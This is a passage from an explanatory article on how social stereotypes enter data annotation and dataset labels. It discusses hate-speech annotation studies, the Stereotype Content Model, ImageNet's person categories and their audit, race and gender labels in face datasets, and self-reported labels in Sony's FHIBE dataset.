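# Social stereotypes in data annotation and dataset labels

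## What it means for a label to encode a stereotype

Data annotation means assigning labels, scores or descriptions to data items for training or testing machine-learning models. An annotator might read a social-media post and mark it as hateful or harmless, or look at a photograph and pick "dog" or "doctor" from a list. A model trained on enough labelled items learns to predict the labels for new ones. Hate-speech filters, photo-search tools and programs that outline tumours on medical scans all depend on such labels. Chatbots do too, because their developers train them on judgments about which of two answers is better. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but large language models now do a growing share.

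A dataset of ordinary posts and pictures can carry a prejudiced pattern if annotators interpret the same behaviour differently depending on who displays it. A model trained on that dataset may then apply the pattern to millions of people. Finding out whether this happens, and how often, requires a definition of stereotyping, because labels can also be distributed unequally across social groups for other reasons.

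### One post and one photograph

A company that wants a hate-speech filter and a photo-search tool might start with raw data that includes a post and a photograph. The post complains that immigrants "come here and take over while nobody in this town does a thing", and the photograph shows a woman in a hospital corridor wearing a white coat, with a stethoscope round her neck.

Somebody at the company first has to decide on the label taxonomy, the list or hierarchy of categories from which annotators may choose. The post may have only two possible labels, "hate" and "not hate", while the photograph may have a list of occupations. If that list has "doctor" and "nurse" but no "medical worker" or "cannot tell", annotators must guess between them, even though the photograph may not show which is right. A list can also contain categories that nobody should apply to a stranger's photograph, as critics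 found among the person categories of ImageNet, a widely used image collection.

The annotation guidelines come next, and they give annotators instructions, definitions and worked examples. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, studied one hate-speech pipeline from end to end. Its definition of hate speech covered language that "intends to attack the dignity of a group of people" by inciting violence or hatred. It is unclear whether the post about immigrants meets this definition, because it mentions no violence and a reader has to infer the intention.

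Then the company recruits annotators, and the labels depend a good deal on whom it finds. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues worked with two very different pools. One was a sample of 1,228 American adults, of whom 857 passed checks on their understanding of the definition. The other was a group of 18 undergraduate research assistants in psychology who had read a coding manual and passed a test of about thirty messages. This group had already labelled the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three of them read each post, which produced 91,967 annotations in all.

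When several annotators label the same item, their answers have to be merged into one. Suppose two annotators mark the immigration post as hateful and a third does not. Under majority vote, the post is labeled hateful, and that label becomes its ground truth, the label the developers treat as correct. The merged label doesn't record the disagreement, which Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measure as the number of annotator pairs who disagree divided by the total number of pairs. Here two of the three pairs disagree, which gives 0.67, the highest possible value for three people answering a yes-or-no question.

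Finally, the company trains a classifier on part of the labelled data and tests it on the rest. In the Gab study, the split was 80% to 20%, and the process was repeated a hundred times with different random subsets. The merged labels are used for both training and testing, so a classifier that reproduces a stereotyped label in the test set is counted as correct.

The photograph passes through the same stages, and software often proposes a first label for a person to correct. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* that annotation quality depends on the task objective, the guidelines, the raters' experience, the labelling tools and automated first drafts, among other things. Any of these can vary systematically with the race, sex or age of the people concerned.

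### Stereotypes, and when they do harm

A stereotype is a generalisation that ascribes traits to people because of the social group they seem to belong to. The Stereotype Content Model, the most influential account in social psychology, treats stereotypes more broadly than everyday usage, which suggests something hostile. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) starts from the idea that people who meet a stranger or an unfamiliar group want to know whether they mean well (warmth) and whether they can act on their intentions (competence). Nine samples of respondents rated groups defined by gender, ethnicity, race, class, age and disability, and many groups scored high on one dimension and low on the other. Each combination of warmth and competence is associated with a different emotion.

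| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Pity: elderly people, housewives | Admiration: one's own group, the middle class |
| Low warmth | Contempt: welfare recipients | Envy: Asians, Jews, career women, the rich |

The entries describe beliefs common in American society at the time, not facts about the groups. Respondents saw high-status groups as competent and groups that competed with their own as cold. Fiske and colleagues argue that even the flattering half of a mixed stereotype benefits dominant groups, because calling a subordinate group sweet and harmless rewards it for remaining subordinate.

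A label can encode a stereotype without being an insult. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) count a positive, negative or neutral statement as stereotyping if it presents a group's members as similar to one another and different from outsiders, and treats the trait it attributes to them as a mark of genuine membership. The "model minority" image of Asian Americans is a positive stereotype under this definition.

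Researchers need to test which associations are stereotypes, since their intuitions have been unreliable. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people about the 80 object categories in COCO, a standard image dataset. Only 13 categories were called gender-stereotyped by more than half of the people who saw them, including handbags for women and trucks for men. Earlier work had treated it as stereotyping when a model associated spoons with women and keyboards with men, but no respondent made either link. Only 11 to 30 people judged each object, so the exact fractions are imprecise, but a widely shared stereotype about keyboards would probably have shown up among the 15 people asked about them.

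Whether a label encodes a stereotype is a separate question from whether it causes harm. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when members of a group unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources such as jobs, loans and housing. Representational harm occurs when a system's outputs affect how people understand a group, and therefore the group's standing in society. The same output can cause both. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records when somebody searches for African American names. Showing the advertisement is a representational harm, and it also causes allocational harm if a lender sees it and turns the applicant down. On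 this account, a stereotype in a label is harmful when it helps to keep a group in a lower position or unfairly deprives its members of opportunities or resources.

In psychological experiments, Wang and colleagues showed people mock image-search pages containing errors, such as a picture of a woman with no oven in the results for "oven". Errors that reinforced a stereotype felt worse to participants than errors that did not, and women reported this more than men. The errors produced little immediate change in participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, though a brief exposure cannot tell us much about the effects of years of exposure. People's sense of harm is also an imperfect guide to policy. Men tended to object more when the system wrongly detected cosmetics on men than on women, possibly because the error threatened their masculinity.

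### A counterfactual test

A label for hatefulness or professionalism measures something nobody can observe directly, which social scientists call a "construct." In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms from computational systems arise from a mismatch between a construct and how it is measured. Labels that encode a stereotype have this kind of mismatch. They systematically depend on group membership, or on cues to it, in the direction of the stereotype, rather than on the property that the dataset's makers wanted to record.

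The definition suggests a test in which a researcher changes one social factor, keeps the relevant content of the item fixed, and checks whether the label changes as the stereotype would predict. The factor may be the group cue in the item, the annotator's beliefs or the list of categories. For example, the researcher could replace the woman in the hospital corridor with a man in the same coat, give the immigration post to annotators who think well of immigrants and to others who do not, or offer the same annotators a list that includes "medical worker".

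The cleanest test is to change the cue, as researchers have long done when auditing finished models. Katzman and colleagues describe audits that re-take photographs with wigs, generate faces with altered features, or pair similarly composed pictures of male and female chief executives. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, applied the method to 19 language models used as annotators. He wrote 211 short biographical texts, varied only the names to suggest different ethnic groups, and asked the models yes-or-no questions about the person. Asian names made 17 of the 19 models more likely to answer that the person was intelligent, and 18 less likely to answer that the person was sociable. This combination of higher intelligence and lower sociability matches the envy cell of the table above.

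The name results show a consistent tilt toward the stereotypes, but mostly a slight one. The gap for intelligence averaged 4.3 percentage points. For Black names and aggressiveness, 18 of 19 models leaned the stereotyped way, but by an average of 1.2 points, and only one model's gap was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Across all 2,964 combinations of model, group and question, 116 reached significance. The 19 models also can't be treated as independent observations, because they were trained on overlapping text.

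All 19 models, however, rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points, and Arab names gained 7.6 points. Those labels still depend on the group cue, which is a fault in a measurement, but they fall outside the definition because they run against the familiar stereotype. When Törnberg signalled race through dialect instead, using matched sentences in Standard American English and African American English (AAE, a rule-governed variety that many African Americans use), hireability ratings were 30.5 points lower for AAE. The two cues to the same group moved the ratings in opposite directions, so finding no stereotyping with names does not rule it out with dialect.

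The dialect comparison also depends on a judgment about what counts as relevant content. The largest gap, 77 points, was for "professional tone". Törnberg holds that linguistics gives no basis for such a penalty. A sceptic could reply that "professional tone" just means sounding the way conventional employers expect. Dialect would then be part of what the label records, and the prejudice would lie in having that category at all. This reply is weaker for anger and toxicity, where the gaps were smaller, at 15 and 9 points, but the two versions stated the same things.

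Beliefs are harder to vary, since no experimenter can assign annotators a prejudice at random, but researchers can measure beliefs and look for an association with labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had 857 participants rate eight groups on friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness (for warmth) and on intelligence (for competence), then label posts that mentioned those groups. Each extra point of perceived competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group. Other differences between the annotators could also explain such an association. For both beliefs and category lists, a shift in labels counts as evidence of a stereotype only if it differs by group, because a strict annotator marks more posts as hateful whoever they concern, and a short list forces annotators to guess about everybody.

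### Noise, sampling and an unequal world

Most mistakes have nothing to do with stereotypes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Jacobs and Wallach use height measurements to explain the difference between error and bias. Ruler readings scatter around the true value, and their average approaches it as the readings accumulate. On dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, and averaging more reports does not remove this bias.

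*How to be fair?* (2024) treats label bias formally, as a chance of changing the label that depends on the original label and on the group. Let p be the probability that a post truly deserves the label "hateful". Suppose annotators wrongly mark a harmless post as hateful with probability u, and wrongly clear a hateful one with probability d. The probability q that the post ends up with the label is then

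q = u + (1 − u − d) × p

With random label noise, the error rates u and d are the same for every group. Suppose 20% of posts about each of two groups are truly hateful and both error rates are 5%. The dataset then shows 23% for each group. If annotators instead wrongly flag 15% of harmless posts about the second group, its figure rises to 31%, creating a false gap of eight points. Equal error rates cannot create such a gap and can only shrink a real one, provided annotators are right more often than wrong. Parikh and colleagues add, citing earlier work on medical images, that models tolerate random noise fairly well but are sensitive to group-dependent errors even at modest scales.

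Sampling bias is a skew in the selection of items developers collect, and it can exist even when every label is correct. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She adds pictures of women, which reduces the problem. A colleague tries the same fix on a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from human ratings and favours men. Adding more examples of women doesn't help, because the ratings themselves treated women differently and the new examples had the same bias.

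A model can also learn a stereotype from accurate labels if they describe an unequal world. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Even if annotators correctly labeled a representative set of photographs of chief executives, a model trained on them would learn to associate the job with men. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. The counterfactual test does not detect it, because a woman who runs a company gets the same label as a man who does. Whether the inequality is a defect in the data depends on one's assumptions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic that in principle should not exist, and notes that someone who takes observed differences at face value will regard them as legitimate.

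### Four hard cases

If an annotator labels a photograph of a woman at a stove "cooking", the label is true, and a man at the same stove would presumably get it too. On its own, the label encodes no stereotype, even though ovens are one of the few objects that a majority of Wang and colleagues' respondents (12 of 23) associated with women. But annotators who describe pictures also choose what to leave out. Katzman and colleagues point to tagging systems that tend to tag men by profession and women by appearance, and they regard this as stereotyping even where each tag is correct. Similarly, if annotators write "chef" for the man and "cooking" for the woman, both labels are accurate, but together they encode a stereotype. Identifying stereotypes therefore requires examining the pattern of labels across many matched items.

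Labelling a woman in a white coat "nurse" seems to be the clearest case of a label encoding a stereotype. If a man in the same coat would be labelled "doctor", the label depends on gender. Because most nurses are women, guessing from gender may be right more often than chance. But the label then records what the annotator expects of women in hospitals, when the dataset's makers wanted this woman's occupation. A "cannot tell" option would have been more honest. The well-known instances of female doctors tagged as nurses, including those Katzman and colleagues mention, are outputs of tagging systems. They show that a model acquired the association somewhere, but not that annotators supplied it.

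Labelling a smiling stranger "trustworthy" raises a different problem, because a photograph does not show character and so there is no correct label to compare against. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) uses the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complex construct onto data that represent it poorly or not at all, and this label is probably an example. The label is invalid for everyone, but it encodes a stereotype only if annotators apply it more often to some groups than to others when the smiles are equally broad. The risk that annotators will rely on stereotypes is still high, because the photograph gives them so little evidence and trustworthiness is one of the traits that make up warmth in the Stereotype Content Model.

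The last case has no annotators in the usual sense. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software scored each patient's risk, and the hospital under study automatically selected those who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The developers had left race out of the inputs. The problem was the label, because they had trained the software to predict next year's medical costs and treated the result as a measure of need.

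The algorithm's cost predictions were reasonably fair. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models that differed only in the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions.

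The cost label meets half of the definition of encoding a stereotype because it depends on race at equal levels of illness, although the evidence for this is a statistical comparison and not a swap. Choosing cost as the label required no belief about Black patients. Stereotypes may still have contributed to the spending gap, since the possible reasons the researchers list are poverty, distrust of the health system, direct discrimination and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients, including their tolerance of pain. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of problem measurement bias, where a convenient proxy stands in for the quantity of interest and its errors differ by group. The case shows that a skewed label does not always reflect prejudice, and that a label chosen without prejudice is not necessarily safe.

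### The argument in four premises

The claim that annotation puts harmful stereotypes into models is really a chain of claims:

1. Labels for the same item shift with social cues, annotators' beliefs or category lists.
2. The shift follows stereotypes.
3. The shift survives aggregation, the merging of several answers into one ground-truth label.
4. Models trained on the labels learn it.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from experiments that use matched items differing in one cue, or that randomly assign annotators to different category lists. These experiments also need to measure how often an annotator gives different answers to the same question, because this ordinary inconsistency can be mistaken for an effect of the cue or category list.

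Testing the second premise requires a measure of the stereotype that does not come from the labels, preferably one that researchers fix in advance. Surveys like the one on COCO objects and ratings of warmth and competence can both provide this. Without such a measure, researchers can find a stereotype to fit nearly any gap after the fact. The warmth and competence model makes this especially easy because it has four cells, each with its own emotion.

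To test the third, researchers need the individual answers as well as the merged ones, but published datasets commonly contain only the merged ones. Researchers cannot safely extrapolate from one to the other. In the study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, lay participants gave more hate labels to posts about groups they saw as competent, while the majority labels of trained annotators included fewer hate labels for groups associated with competence in ordinary English. The two pools differed in training and background, and the posts and the way of measuring the stereotype were also different.

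Testing the fourth premise requires comparing models that differ only in their labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness. A biased classifier is weak evidence by itself, because most current text classifiers start from a language model that has already learned associations from large amounts of ordinary writing. Those associations would be present even if every annotator had been fair.

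## Category lists for people

A dataset's label taxonomy can introduce stereotypes even if every annotator is fair-minded. The list may contain slurs, or judgments of character, such as "loser", that a photograph can't support. It may also have so few categories for people that annotators have to put many people into ones that don't fit. Critics have found all of these faults in ImageNet.

### How ImageNet got its person categories

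Researchers at Princeton and Stanford first presented ImageNet in 2009, and it grew to about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. Its makers wanted pictures for as many English nouns as possible, so that others could train programs to recognise the things they named. Members of the team later described the procedure in an audit of the dataset, *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019).

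The nouns came from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton researchers developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy of "is a" relations, such as "a coffee table is a table". The ImageNet team adopted WordNet's branch for people, along with those for plants, animals and artefacts. It dropped any category whose WordNet definition carried a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many insulting terms had no warning.

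Next, the team entered each noun into several image search engines, adding search terms and translations to get more variety. Search engines of the time were only about 10% accurate, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to filter the results. Each worker saw a noun, its definition and a batch of candidate pictures, and clicked every picture that showed what the noun named. A picture entered the dataset once enough workers agreed that it matched the noun.

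This is a sensible way to collect pictures of Burmese cats, but it has an odd consequence with pictures of people, because the workers never said what they thought a picture showed. *Excavating AI*, the best-known critique of the dataset, which the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published in 2019, describes a photograph of a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat, labelled "snob". Presumably a search for "snob" had returned the picture. The workers could accept or reject it, but they could not suggest a different label, such as "passenger".

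### Insults and invisible traits

ImageNet's person branch had more than 2,800 categories. Many were harmless, such as "trumpeter" and "cheerleader", but others concerned race, nationality, wealth, character and morals, including "bad person", "hypocrite" and "failure". Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac". They compare this labeling with physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces and bodies. ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, although people's appearance doesn't show their academic rank.

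Like "trustworthy", a label such as "kleptomaniac" encodes a stereotype only if some groups receive it more readily than others. Crawford and Paglen chose striking examples and did not count labels by group, so their essay cannot settle whether that happened. No count is needed where the category list itself ties a label to gender. One picture of a woman smiling in a bikini carried a string of words for a promiscuous or slovenly woman, a label that a man in swimming trunks could not have received.

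The hierarchy could also encode a stereotype without any annotator's involvement. ImageNet had a category called "hermaphrodite", an outdated and offensive term for intersex people, under "bisexual", which was under "sensualist". Since each step in the hierarchy means "is a", this placement defined every intersex person as a bisexual and a sensualist.

Crawford and Paglen launched a website called ImageNet Roulette to show the public the categories. Its developer had trained a classifier on the person categories alone. The site detected faces in users' photographs and returned each photograph with the label the classifier chose. It went viral in September 2019. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reported that white users regularly got wildly wrong occupations, while people of colour reported being labelled with slurs. The site labelled an editor at the technology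 site The Verge a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant". One Black user wrote that it returned only racial terms for every picture, although "doctor" and "parent" were also available.

That last complaint reflects another flaw in the list, which treated races and occupations as alternatives. A classifier that gives each face a single label can then call somebody Black or a doctor, but not both. The reports are anecdotes, and users had reason to share the most shocking results. Crawford and Paglen called the site a provocation. It showed what the person categories contained, not what commercial products built on ImageNet did. The slurs came from WordNet, although Ruiz wrote that the system inevitably reflected the prejudices of its low-paid workers.

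### The maintainers' audit

The ImageNet team had begun its own review before the website became famous. Pictures in the person branch went offline in January 2019. In September, five days after Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition on the subject in Milan, the team announced that it would remove about 600,000 images and said it had been working on fairness problems for a year.

Yang and colleagues examined 2,832 person categories in two stages. First, 12 graduate students from four countries flagged every category they considered unsafe, either because the term was offensive in itself or because it was "sensitive" and could offend if misapplied, such as terms for religion or sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593 categories, and Ruiz reports that 438 were offensive and 1,155 sensitive. The flagged categories held slightly more than half of the pictures in the person branch. The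 students judged only the names of the categories, and Yang and colleagues warn that a "safe" name does not make it possible or ethical to infer the label from somebody's appearance.

In the second stage, Yang and colleagues tested whether a picture could show each of the 1,239 remaining categories. They used a measure from the psychology of language called imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Crowdworkers rated each category from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy), and the team averaged the ratings. To catch careless workers, the team included 20 categories with obvious answers and discarded all ratings from anyone who did badly on them. The median score was 2.60. With a cut-off of 4, only 158 categories remained, about 6% of the original person branch. These included "rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20), while "bookworm" (3.77), "job candidate" (2.64)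 and "hobbyist" (1.20) were removed.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ease of imagining is only a proxy for what they wanted to measure. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing visible separates daughters from other women. Raters with a daughter may have pictured her. Unfamiliar words scored low because raters did not know what to picture. "Cotter", which means a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

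A stereotype also makes a word easy to picture. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) looked through the 158 surviving categories and found that "rapper" contained only Black men and "legal representative" only men in business suits. An imageability cut-off removes only the categories people can't picture, so it keeps those for which they share a vivid but narrow image. Yang and colleagues note that "bridegroom" also scored 5.0 because of culturally biased imagery, and they ask whether such categories should stay.

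Luccioni and Crawford also object that the audit kept "friend" and "stranger", though a photograph of one person cannot show either relationship. They add that the audit never defined safety, which is a little unfair, since the students had working definitions of "offensive" and "sensitive". But Luccioni and Crawford's other examples are hard to answer, because a review of category names could not have caught them. "Sleeper" contains people photographed unawares on trains and in bed, and "model" consists almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic.

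### When agreement is a warning

Over a thousand categories that people find hard to picture had passed ImageNet's human check. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to workers' tendency to say yes when asked whether a picture contains something. They add that ImageNet required more agreement for difficult categories, but there were so many candidate pictures that a few were always likely to get through.

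Search engines are the most important reason these categories contain stereotypes. Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph whether a person is Bahamian, but a search for "Bahamian" returns the most distinctive pictures, such as people in traditional costume, and workers who see the costume agree that the label fits. Although each label may be true, the category as a whole presents Bahamians as people in costume, and a model trained on it has no other examples of Bahamians to learn from.

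Dataset makers usually treat high agreement among annotators as a sign of quality. But if a photograph cannot show the property in question, the agreement must have another source, which may be a shared stereotype or a shared mistake. The category "ancient", for example, meant a person who lived in ancient times, but search engines returned pictures of ancient artefacts, and some workers approved them without reading the definition.

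Yang and colleagues then trained a classifier on 143 of the categories that the students had marked as safe, with 1,000 pictures of each. It was right 63.8% of the time on easily pictured categories and 53.0% on the others, and the correlation between imageability and accuracy was weak (0.23). Random guessing among 143 categories would be right less than 1% of the time, so the pictures within the supposedly non-visual categories must have had a lot in common. For "ancient", the classifier was right 89% of the time. Some of these similarities probably reflect stereotypes, but colours and backgrounds also help a classifier, and the experiment could not separate their effects from those of stereotypes.

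### Two objections

The first objection is that hardly anyone used these categories. Most research on ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories chosen for an annual competition, and only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

Luccioni and Crawford replied with a survey of 65 pretrained image models in a popular software library. Of these, 24 were trained on the uncorrected 2011 version of the full dataset, and only one on the corrected 2021 version. Another 38 were trained on in-house variants of the 2011 version at Google or Microsoft, and two on a version trimmed by outside researchers. Twenty of the 65 models came out after the corrected version, so its late release explains only part of the result.

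The survey shows that the correction barely spread, but it only partly answers the objection. All 65 models had been trained on one of the large versions, so the figures don't measure how often developers choose the large dataset over the small one. Developers also tend to retrain such a model with their own categories, after which it no longer outputs "loser". A count of dataset versions can't show whether any trace of the old categories remains in the model. However, Luccioni and Crawford cite a later count that found faces in 17% of the small version's images, and Yang and colleagues cite work in which models trained on that version made errors consistent with racial stereotypes.

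Michael Lyons, who studies the perception of facial expressions, raised a different objection in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), that Crawford and Paglen lump together datasets with quite different origins and purposes. Their model example of a training set was JAFFE, a collection of facial expressions posed by ten Japanese women, which Lyons had helped to create. They wrote that it assumed a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true emotional state.

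Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, answers that JAFFE came with no claim about felt emotions. Sixty observers rated every picture from 1 to 5 on each of six emotion words, and a file supplied with the pictures included a warning that expressions are always mixtures. The ratings also recorded a lot of disagreement. The highest-rated word matched the expression the researchers had requested in every happy pose, but in only 25% of the fear poses. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one of the angry poses as anger. Lyons adds that Crawford and Paglen exhibited the faces without the women's consent, a practice they condemn in others.

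This is a fair correction to the claim that every training set rests on the same naive assumptions, but it does not defend ImageNet, whose person labels Lyons calls "bizarre and demeaning". The later use of JAFFE supports part of the critique. Other researchers adopted it as a benchmark for classifying expressions, and this kind of reuse can reduce careful ratings to a crude category list. Lyons concedes that users who skip the documentation might mistake the labels for emotions.

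### Race, gender and attractiveness

Few people defend insulting categories, but there is more disagreement about the ordinary race and gender categories that are common in face datasets. UTKFace has over 20,000 pictures, labeled with two gender codes and five race codes, the last of which is "Others". FairFace has 108,501 pictures, labeled with two genders and seven races. It was designed to be balanced between groups, and researchers still use it to look for bias in newer systems. For example, *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) uses it to audit models that link pictures to text.

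Crawford and Paglen compare such lists to race classification in apartheid South Africa, where officials sorted people into four groups by appearance and reputation, and later reclassified many of them. Luccioni and Crawford call the assumption behind the lists "automated essentialism", the belief that a person has a fixed identity that a program can infer from visible features.

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether racial categories carry stereotypes. They trained one classifier on each of four face datasets, including FairFace, that shared the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian. Each classifier learned how its dataset's annotators assigned race. Khan and Fu then ran all four classifiers on the same new faces, from two ethnic groups for each category, and used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the classifiers agreed. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement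 and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Category | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
| White | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |
| Asian | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |
| South Asian | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |

Among people whom annotators had labelled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree if the person was blond. Khan and Fu conclude that each category has a stereotypical look and tends to exclude people who lack it. Very high agreement is therefore a reason for suspicion, as it was when workers agreed about Bahamians. Black was the most consistent category overall, which Khan and Fu attribute to a narrow idea of who is Black.

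The samples were small, at 27 to 49 faces per group, and sampling bias could also explain the disagreement. If the datasets contained few Ethiopians, the classifiers would disagree about Ethiopian faces whatever the annotators believed. Khan and Fu partly addressed this by splitting each dataset into thirds and training a classifier on each third. In three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite training on far fewer pictures. So the datasets seem to follow different rules for assigning race. The test is less helpful for a group that all four datasets might lack, and Khan and Fu suggest that Ethiopians were poorly represented.

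Any labeling rules built into FairFace have spread to other datasets. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) used a FairFace model to help label the people in two datasets for training programs that estimate where people are looking. The model proposed one of three ethnicities and one of two genders for each person, and a human annotator corrected apparent mistakes or marked the ethnicity as "unsure". The annotator would have missed any mistakes that matched their own idea of what a group looks like.

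Adding more gender options to a list achieves little if annotators still have to guess. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which adds automatic labels to a very large web collection, cites an earlier dataset, FACET, in which annotators could choose "nonbinary" but did so for less than 1% of people. This is probably because nonbinary gender often has no visible sign, so annotators choose "male" or "female" instead and misgender some of the people in the pictures.

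Even perfect agreement between annotators on the gender of people in photographs would not show that the labels match how those people identify. *SynPAIN* (2025), a dataset of computer-generated faces showing pain, reports that two annotators agreed on the gender of every face, and cites this as evidence that the labels are unambiguous. But the faces don't belong to real people, so they have no gender identity for the labels to match. The annotators recognised the conventional signs of a man or a woman, which can legitimately be recorded as perceived gender.

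Attractiveness differs from both. CelebA, a popular collection of celebrity photographs, has "attractive" among its 40 yes-or-no labels. Annotators can see the face, and most could easily picture an attractive person, so the label would pass an imageability test. But it records the annotators' taste as if it were a feature of the celebrity. Yang and colleagues describe quantifying beauty as an ethically questionable task. Graded ratings from identified groups of observers, like those in JAFFE, would at least show whose taste the label reflects. Whether that taste follows racial or gender stereotypes depends on the annotators.

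The yes-or-no format encourages people to treat annotators' judgments as facts. In *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark for fairness research, at least three annotators gave each picture 42 yes-or-no labels, and a majority vote decided each one. "Asian" and "male" appear in the same format as labels for glasses and beards.

### Measuring discrimination without categories

The main defence of race and gender labels is that nobody can detect unequal treatment of groups without knowing who belongs to them. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, describe the lack of such labels as a key obstacle. They labelled the faces in a standard face detection benchmark by perceived ethnicity and sex. Using these labels, they found that detectors performed notably worse on Black faces, and that leaving Black people out of the training data increased the disparity more than leaving out any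 other ethnic group.

Despite their criticism, Khan and Fu accept that measuring fairness in practice requires real-world groups. They cite Hanna and colleagues, who argue that racial categories cannot be ignored because people are affected by what race others believe they are. This is a strong reply to the charge of essentialism. If the question is how a system treats people who look Black, then perceived race is the right thing to record, and the mistake is presenting it as identity.

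The reply justifies having some categories, but not any particular list. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, examined how five image generators depict occupations. They used only three racial and two gender categories, to make the labels more reliable and the groups large enough to compare. This excluded pictures that annotators saw as Latino or Middle Eastern from the totals. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the audit therefore could not have detected a stereotype about either group.

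Yang and colleagues had workers label the perceived gender (with an "unsure" option), skin colour and age of people in the remaining ImageNet categories. To limit harm, they decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, and planned a web tool that would let users rebalance a category without seeing the labels.

### Asking people who they are

A more thorough solution is to let the people in the pictures label themselves. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) present Sony's FHIBE dataset, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. All consented and were paid. They reported their own pronouns and ancestry, could choose more than one ancestral region, and could write their own answer if the list did not suit them. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns because people usually share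 these publicly, whereas gender identity can be sensitive. They preferred ancestry to race because racial categories vary between countries.

FHIBE also applies the idea of imageability better than ImageNet did. Checkers could record a different opinion about visible features such as apparent eye colour, but this did not overwrite the person's own answer. They were told not to check pronouns or nationality.

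Self-reported labels can expose errors that guessed labels would hide. Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, and found that it often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". An annotator who judges gender by hair would make the same mistake, so the guessed label would match the model's output and an audit would miss the error.

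Self-report depends on people being honest. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that someone other than the person pictured had submitted them. They think their own ethical choices may have encouraged this, since vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, which gave people a reason to misrepresent themselves. Detailed categories also leave little data for each group. When Xiang and colleagues combined age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, they had 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. Raza and colleagues avoided this problem by using so few categories.

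Xiang and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 on collecting images for FHIBE, about $30 for each one that passed their checks, and roughly $450,000 more on fixed costs. At $30 per image, a collection the size of ImageNet's original person branch would cost about $35 million. FHIBE is therefore a dataset for testing models, and Xiang and colleagues say that collecting training data this way will need further research. Self-report is also seldom possible for pictures already in circulation, because researchers usually cannot reach the people in them. The 2026 studies of face detection and gaze both used existing collections and relied on how people looked.

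## Instructions, examples and free descriptions

Even with a sound list of categories, the designers of a labelling task must decide how annotators should apply it. They do this when they write the guidelines, choose worked examples, lay out the screen and decide whether to show a suggested answer. In some tasks they offer no list and ask annotators to describe items in their own words. Each of these choices can change what the same people say about the same items, although several of the best experiments on this did not measure stereotypes.

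### Two kinds of guidelines

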